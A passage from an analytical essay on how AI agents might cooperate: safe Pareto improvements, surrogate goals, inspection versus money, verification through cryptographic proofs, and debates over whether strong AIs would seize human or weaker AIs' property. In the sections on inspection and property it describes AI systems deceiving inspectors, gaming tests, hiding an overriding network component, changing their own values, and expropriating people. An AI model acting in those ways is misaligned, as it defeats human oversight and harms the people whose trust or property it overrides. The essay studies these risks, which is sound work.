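If each representative demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff would rise from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments only have to assume that representatives ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. They don't have to predict how often representatives will demand the desert, or agree on who deserves it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to people who choose between games for others to play, such as the designers of a market.

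Each parliament also needs to know that the other's representative is following the strange instructions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, note that this seems to require detailed knowledge of how the representative makes decisions. They propose a "token game" instead. The players first assign real actions, or a lottery over real actions, to each combination of moves in the game. They then write down their moves, reveal them together, and carry out what they had assigned to that combination. Outsiders can check afterwards whether the players kept their promise, so a court could enforce it.

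*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) tested several methods on random two-player games, with 50,000 games for each size from three to nine moves per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and larger. It also tended to make agreeing on which improvement to adopt harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other.

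The same paper describes a way to use an outside investor. In one version of Chicken, the players crash and get −9 each if both dare, while every other combination of moves is worth 6 in total. The players write down their moves but always carry out an outcome worth 6, then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff the written moves would have produced. If both wrote "dare", together they pay the investor 24, which leaves them with −9 each. Their incentives are the same as in the original game, but they never crash.

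The investor pays for this claim in advance. If each player writes "dare" one time in six, the claim is worth 24/36, or 2/3, on average. If the investor pays that price, the players' combined average payoff rises from 5⅓ to 6, the highest possible. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that utility can pass between the players and the investor without loss. In practice, such transfers would probably require a currency, because the investor may have no use for computing or laboratory time. Even agents that are very good at making commitments could therefore benefit from money.

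Agents may still refuse a safe improvement because, if a failed negotiation becomes less harmful, the other side may make higher demands from the start. The two sides may also insist on different improvements, which leaves them with a new bargaining problem.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial answer. In its example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their clients. One time slot is worth 3 to the first client and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants do not agree, both clients get 0. Programs that "renegotiate" first work out what would happen if each held out for its own client's favourite slot. If the result is bad for both and the programs propose the same alternative, they switch to it. Here they could switch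 to the third slot, where each client gets 1, the same as if its assistant had accepted the other client's favourite slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never loses by being willing to renegotiate this far, assuming that agents can read each other's programs, choose them simultaneously and do not expect others to punish a willingness to renegotiate. In general, this guarantees each agent at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. It does not guarantee more, and in the example the clients could have shared a total of 4 instead of 2. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda lists as open questions whether their result still holds if one agent commits first, or if agents cannot verify exactly how others would have acted in different circumstances.

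The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. One type is a surrogate goal, which the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. An agent gives its successor an additional goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten the successor will threaten that goal instead of the one the agent originally cared about. If someone carries out the threat, the agent loses little. A strict rule against an AI changing its values without human approval could make this impossible in a crisis where the AI could not reach anyone. But developers have good reason to want such a rule, because an AI that can change its own values is harder to control.

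## When checking is costly: the case for money and the replies

Conditional disclosure, program equilibrium and merging all require one agent to learn a lot about how another makes decisions. A seller who takes currency needs to know much less. If A pays B in tokens for a week of laboratory time, B only has to check that the tokens are genuine and expect others to accept them. B doesn't have to know what A wants, how A reasons or whether A will still exist next month.

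The case for money is that AI systems may often continue to find it more practical to check a token than to check each other, because neural networks are hard to understand, inspection can expose secrets, and no contract covers every event. The opposing view is that AI systems will become so good at inspecting each other, or at making themselves easy to inspect, that this difference will stop mattering.

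### How many deals justify an inspection

As an illustration, suppose an agent inspects a partner whenever

number of deals × gain per deal > verification cost

The gain per deal is what two agents save by trusting each other instead of paying in tokens. For instance, they might not have to keep tokens in reserve or pay someone to hold deposits. If an inspection costs 1,000 tokens and the gain is 2 tokens per deal, the inspection breaks even after 500 deals. That takes about three weeks for agents that trade every hour and almost 42 years for agents that trade once a month. A single deal with a gain of 5,000 tokens would also justify the inspection.

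Inspections go out of date, however. If A's developers retrain it every three months, B has to recover the cost of each inspection within three months. B may also want a smaller check at every deal to confirm that nothing has changed, and the cost of that check reduces B's gain from the deal. If each check costs 1, B needs 1,000 deals to break even, and if each costs 2 or more, B never breaks even.

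Money looks even better in a large market, because all the agents can share one currency. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2), so if every pair spent 1,000 on inspection, the total would be almost 500 million.

But this comparison is too favourable to money. Most pairs will never trade, and a trusted inspector could examine each agent once and publish the results. That would take 1,000 inspections at a total cost of 1 million, and an agent would need 500 deals in total, rather than 500 with each partner, to justify its inspection. The number of pairs is therefore mainly an argument against agents inspecting each other privately, rather than against inspection in general. The agents would still have to trust the inspector and check that each certificate was genuine and up to date.

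Checking the token also protects only the seller. B can confirm that A has paid, but A still has to find out whether B did the work properly. A can weigh and test metals it buys, but to check an analysis of 10,000 experiments, it may have to repeat much of the analysis or learn something about how B works. A can limit its risk by paying in small amounts, but only if it can judge the work covered by each payment separately. If a week of laboratory time costs 6 tokens and A pays by the hour, it never risks more than about 0.04 tokens at once.

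### Firms, markets and unforeseen events

Coase's 1937 theory of the firm suggests which dealings would move inside a merged agent and which would stay in a market. Coase argued that a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as making it on the market. Firms are especially likely to form where short-term contracts work badly. A buyer who needs a service for a long time often can't say in advance exactly what it will need, so the contract limits what the supplier has to do and lets the buyer decide the details later, as an employment contract does.

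A might know that it will need B's laboratory all year without knowing which experiments it will want to run in October. Even a very capable AI can't write a contract that covers everything. Twenty independent yes-or-no events can combine in more than a million ways, and some combinations will call for different instructions.

Immediate payment avoids the problem of unforeseen events, because once B has delivered and A has paid, neither owes the other anything. But this helps only in short deals. A contract for a year of research leaves the same events uncovered whether A pays in tokens or in favours, while a merged agent can wait until something happens and then decide what to do. Unforeseen events can therefore be a reason to merge when two agents need each other for years.

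Coase also pointed out that an invention can make both firms and markets cheaper to run. The telephone made it easier to manage a distant branch, but also easier to buy from a distant supplier, so its effect on the size of firms depended on which cost fell more. Similarly, AI could make it cheaper to inspect a partner or build a joint successor, but also cheaper to find sellers, compare prices and test goods. Agents would move away from markets only if the costs of inspecting and merging fell by more than the costs of trading.

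### What outsiders can learn about an AI system

How soon inspection could compete with payment depends on how well anyone can examine a neural network. Guive Assadi thinks neural networks resemble biological brains more than software that engineers can verify. Assadi isn't sure that even sharing their parameters would give AIs an advantage over people, who can have their brains scanned. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan replied that developers can record an AI's training data and look at all its neurons. Assadi agreed that the study of AI systems' inner workings is ahead of human neuroscience.

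Outside reviews of AI companies give some evidence of how hard the task is at present. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from this to be low, but said its assessment was limited because its models may be better at acting covertly, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

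METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this assessment in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

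The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so reviewers with more access might have resolved some of these doubts. But the reassurance in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also rested partly on the limited abilities of the models at that time. Reassurance of this kind weakens as models become more capable, unless inspection methods improve too.

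In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

A trading partner usually faces an easier question than these reviewers did. In a single swap of computing for laboratory time, B can accept a fairly high chance of cheating, so a decent track record and some testing could be enough. The reviewers' doubts matter much more for a full merger or a treaty bot with wide powers.

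Inspection can also expose secrets. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep out confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. A trusted inspector for AI agents could likewise publish a verdict without the evidence, but the other agents would then have no way to check its reasoning.

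### Proofs that keep secrets

Cryptography can sometimes prove one fact about a system without exposing the rest. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that can prove a particular model produced a particular reply. The provider first commits to the model, in effect by publishing a fingerprint of its parameters, and later attaches a proof to each reply. The protocol is "zero-knowledge", meaning that a proof reveals nothing beyond the fact it establishes.

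Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports figures for a model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A client can check the proof for a request of around 750 words in 17 seconds. Producing the proofs multiplies the computing needed by about 72, or by 94 at the heaviest load tested. If a reply normally costs 1 cent, a proven reply costs roughly 70 to 95 cents, which is little for a major contract but too much for routine messages.

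FlashProve could prevent A from swapping in a dishonest model after B has tested the original. If B tests A's model for a month and is satisfied, attached proofs let B confirm that the same model is now negotiating. But B still doesn't know how the model will behave in situations the tests did not cover.

The developers also stated and proved FlashProve's main guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI is making such long proofs much easier to produce, as it did for Duclaux and colleagues in their study of DUPOC. But, as Pogorelec notes, Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone still has to check the Lean statements by hand.

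The same difficulty would arise with a proof about a trading partner. A computer can confirm that the proof is correct, but the parties have to decide whether it proves what they care about. They can do this for a short program that releases a deposit when a delivery arrives. Deciding is much harder for a neural network, because nobody has precisely defined, in mathematical terms, what it means for one to keep its promises in good faith. For now, computer-checked proofs are likely to help most with the small programs that carry out a deal. Those include programs that track who owns which tokens, so better proofs could make currency safer too.

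### Inspection between more capable systems

Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of AIs far more capable than those METR reviewed. They suggest that such AIs could inspect each other's minds to verify their honesty. If that were too hard, the AIs could redesign themselves to make their trustworthiness easy to see, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI that both trusted. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might seem like a lot of trouble, but argue that the benefits could be enormous, because guaranteed promises make many new deals possible. In terms of the break-even rule, they are arguing that the gain per deal would be very large. If trust made possible a deal worth 10,000, that deal alone would more than cover an inspection that cost 1,000.

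It is unclear whether inspection gets easier or harder as both sides become more capable. A better inspector can run more tests and understand more of what it sees, but a better cheat can recognise more of the tests and hide its intentions better. The cheat also chooses what to submit. If an inspector catches 99 per cent of dishonest designs, a cheat with a copy of the inspector could try 100 designs in private, find on average one that passes, and submit that one. The inspector could keep its methods secret to prevent this, but that would make it harder to check whether the inspector itself is trustworthy.

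However, an honest system gains from being trusted, so it has a reason to keep full records of its training, choose a simple design and help inspectors understand it. Inspection becomes much easier if dishonest systems can't imitate these measures. But a dishonest system might include a simple, readable component that appears to make the decisions, and a less readable part of the network that can override it.

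The weakest premise in the argument for redesign is that an AI could become easy to inspect without losing much of its ability. Filan thought designers could aim for AIs that are easier to examine, but acknowledged that the trend so far has been toward bigger and more confusing ones. Suppose a readable version of A would produce 80 units of value a day instead of 100. If it gained 2 units per deal, it would need more than ten deals a day to come out ahead. Many systems would do better to stay opaque and use money.

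The weakest part of the opposing argument is its assumption that networks will remain opaque. The reviews of 2025 and 2026 show what people with limited access could establish about current systems. They are much weaker evidence about what AIs could learn from each other if they were better than people at research and had full access to each other's parameters.

The speed of the change also matters. Assadi suggested that AIs might gradually get better at communicating, without any qualitative leap. If so, people would probably see AI systems combine in small ways first, and would have some time to respond before large groups acted as one. Filan thought a sudden leap was possible, because language gave humans a way to coordinate that other animals lack, and it would be a strange coincidence if no further leaps remained. Filan's clearest example was the ability to accurately simulate someone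 else.

Assadi replied that large differences in sophistication often do not prevent trade. Someone who sells ice cream on a beach probably doesn't understand how Amazon organises its business, yet Amazon does not seize the ice cream. Filan accepted this as evidence that few such differences are true leaps, but not that no leaps are left.

Even a gradual fall in the cost of inspection can cause a sudden switch away from money. If the cost of an inspection falls from 1,000 to 100, the break-even point falls from 500 deals to 50. In an economy where some pairs trade daily and others once a year, only some would switch to inspection. But if nearly all pairs expect between 50 and 500 deals, nearly all would switch. Agents that still wanted to use money would then find fewer others willing to accept it.

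### Whether AIs would still need property

Assadi defends property rights rather than money itself, but money depends on ownership. Assadi argues that if AIs can't fully verify each other's intentions, they will have to predict one another's behaviour from past conduct. An AI that helped to seize human property would show the others that ownership was no longer safe, and each would have to wonder whether its own property might be taken next.

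Assadi compares this to Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and take that property, but people everywhere would then fear for their own and have less reason to work and invest. Assadi's main historical example is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

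Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the policy. More importantly, the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed. Filan objected that AIs might instead take property only from owners who produce nothing, such as people living on investments after AIs had taken over all the work. Productive AIs would then have little reason to feel threatened. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that people don't expect a farmer who takes eggs from a hen to steal from them too, and that an AI could likewise betray human owners while remaining reliable towards other AIs.

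Assadi answered that the productive AIs of one period will be obsolete in the next. They will then own property and do nothing useful, like the people they once considered robbing, so they have a reason to oppose a rule that lets others take from the unproductive. Filan noted that this argument assumes AI will keep improving, and considered that plausible, though progress might eventually reach a limit. The argument also assumes that older AIs will have trouble keeping up. Assadi responded that if AIs could be upgraded indefinitely, perhaps humans could be too.

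The two also discussed an economy in which the best possible AIs, which will never become obsolete, do 60 per cent of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. If the strongest AIs seized human property, the weaker ones might fear for their own and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could then destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Americans who conquered Alaska could not copy themselves, so conquest might tempt AIs more.

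Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, and that the weaker AIs might wreck a data centre before anyone could capture it. Small models might also remain the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, in which case the conquerors would have to replace the ones they had destroyed. Filan thought it was an open question whether valuable computers would stay so easy to destroy.

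They also disagreed about whether the fear of setting a precedent is a strong motive. Filan observed that people kill pigs without worrying that AIs might one day treat people that way. Assadi said that most people have never considered this, whereas AIs will know that more advanced AIs are coming. Filan replied that most people who work on the risks of AI are not vegetarians either, although they have had more reason than most to consider the precedent. This is only an informal observation, but it suggests that a distant precedent may not restrain anyone much.

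History offers some support to both sides. Assadi notes that even the Mongols and the conquistadors did not take everything from the peoples they conquered, and that Amazon and an ice cream seller respect each other's property within one legal system. Assadi thinks a society is more likely to lose everything when it suddenly meets a far more powerful one, as happened in Tasmania in the nineteenth century. But the conquistadors fought each other while conquering the Americas, so poor coordination among the powerful is not enough to protect the weak.

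Assadi's argument is therefore most convincing if many kinds of AI develop gradually within human institutions and differ widely in ability, because they would then find it hard to agree on which owners they could safely rob. The argument is least convincing if a clear line separates a group of powerful AIs from everyone else. Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, at 5 to 10 per cent.

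### What money itself relies on

Even if ownership remains secure, money also depends on several other arrangements that protect the token's value. A seller can ignore the buyer's intentions only because those arrangements are already in place.

One of these arrangements is protection against forgery. Digital information is easy to copy, so a digital currency needs a ledger that shows who holds each token. This ledger is a public record, but much simpler than the full history that can replace money in Kocherlakota's theorem. If a forger secretly adds 1,000 tokens to the 1,000 in circulation, each token will eventually buy about half as much. The agents therefore have to trust the ledger's software and whoever can change it.

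Sellers also have to expect that others will accept the currency later. Suppose B can do work that costs it 6 in exchange for a token that would buy goods worth 10. B should accept only if it thinks it has at least a 60 per cent chance of spending the token.

The prospect of a merger could undermine the expectation that tokens can be spent later. Suppose everybody knows that all agents will merge at the end of day 100 and that tokens will then be worthless. Nobody will accept a token on day 100, because it will be too late to spend it. A token received on day 99 will therefore be useless too, so nobody will accept one that day either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the currency fails immediately. An uncertain date does much less harm. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a merger each day, a token that will be worth 10 tomorrow if no merger happens is worth 9.9 today.

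Delivery is a separate problem, because B could accept A's tokens and then refuse to open the laboratory. A would need a court, a deposit or a threat to B's reputation to make B deliver.

The agents can share the cost of the ledger and the enforcement system. If these cost 100,000 a year and support a million deals, they add only 0.1 to the cost of each deal. The agents also have to verify only the few systems that keep the ledger and settle disputes, instead of every partner. But if those systems are advanced AIs, the agents still have to inspect neural networks, and each failure would affect the whole economy.

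### When a stronger party would take instead of paying

In the laboratory project, A pays B 6 tokens for something worth 10 to A. Suppose A expects to run 20 such projects, paying 120 tokens in total. If A is strong enough to seize the laboratory, it can avoid these payments, but it will bear the cost of the attack and may lose trade with other agents that no longer feel safe dealing with it. The table lists all these costs in tokens.

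| | Cost of the attack | Trade lost with others | Total cost of taking | A's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B can defend itself | 100 | 50 | 150 | Pay 120 |
| B is weak, but others would cut A off | 10 | 130 | 140 | Pay 120 |
| B is weak, and others would not react | 10 | 0 | 10 | Take |

In the last case, B could offer a lower price. But it needs at least 2 tokens per project to cover the disruption, or 40 in total, and A can take the laboratory for 10. B might accept less than its costs to keep the laboratory, but it would then lose on every project, in effect paying A to leave it alone. A would also have to refrain from demanding more later. Taking the laboratory becomes even more attractive if A has a good use for the time B spends on its own alloys.

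Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require people to obey the mice's decisions. They can't predict how or when this arrangement would end, but they expect that people would soon hold almost all the power. The comparison leaves out that humans, unlike mice, could negotiate with AIs. Assadi argued that people don't trade with ants because ants can't negotiate, though ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if they understood wages. But being able to negotiate doesn't help the weaker party much if it has nothing to offer and cannot resist.

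A weak owner's best protection may be other agents that fear they could be the next victims. If A gains 13 tokens from trading with each of ten partners, they can cost it 130 tokens by all refusing to deal with it. But each partner would also lose its own gains from the trade, so it would be tempted to let the others do the punishing. To make the threat credible, the partners might need binding commitments to one another and a way to check that everyone was keeping them.
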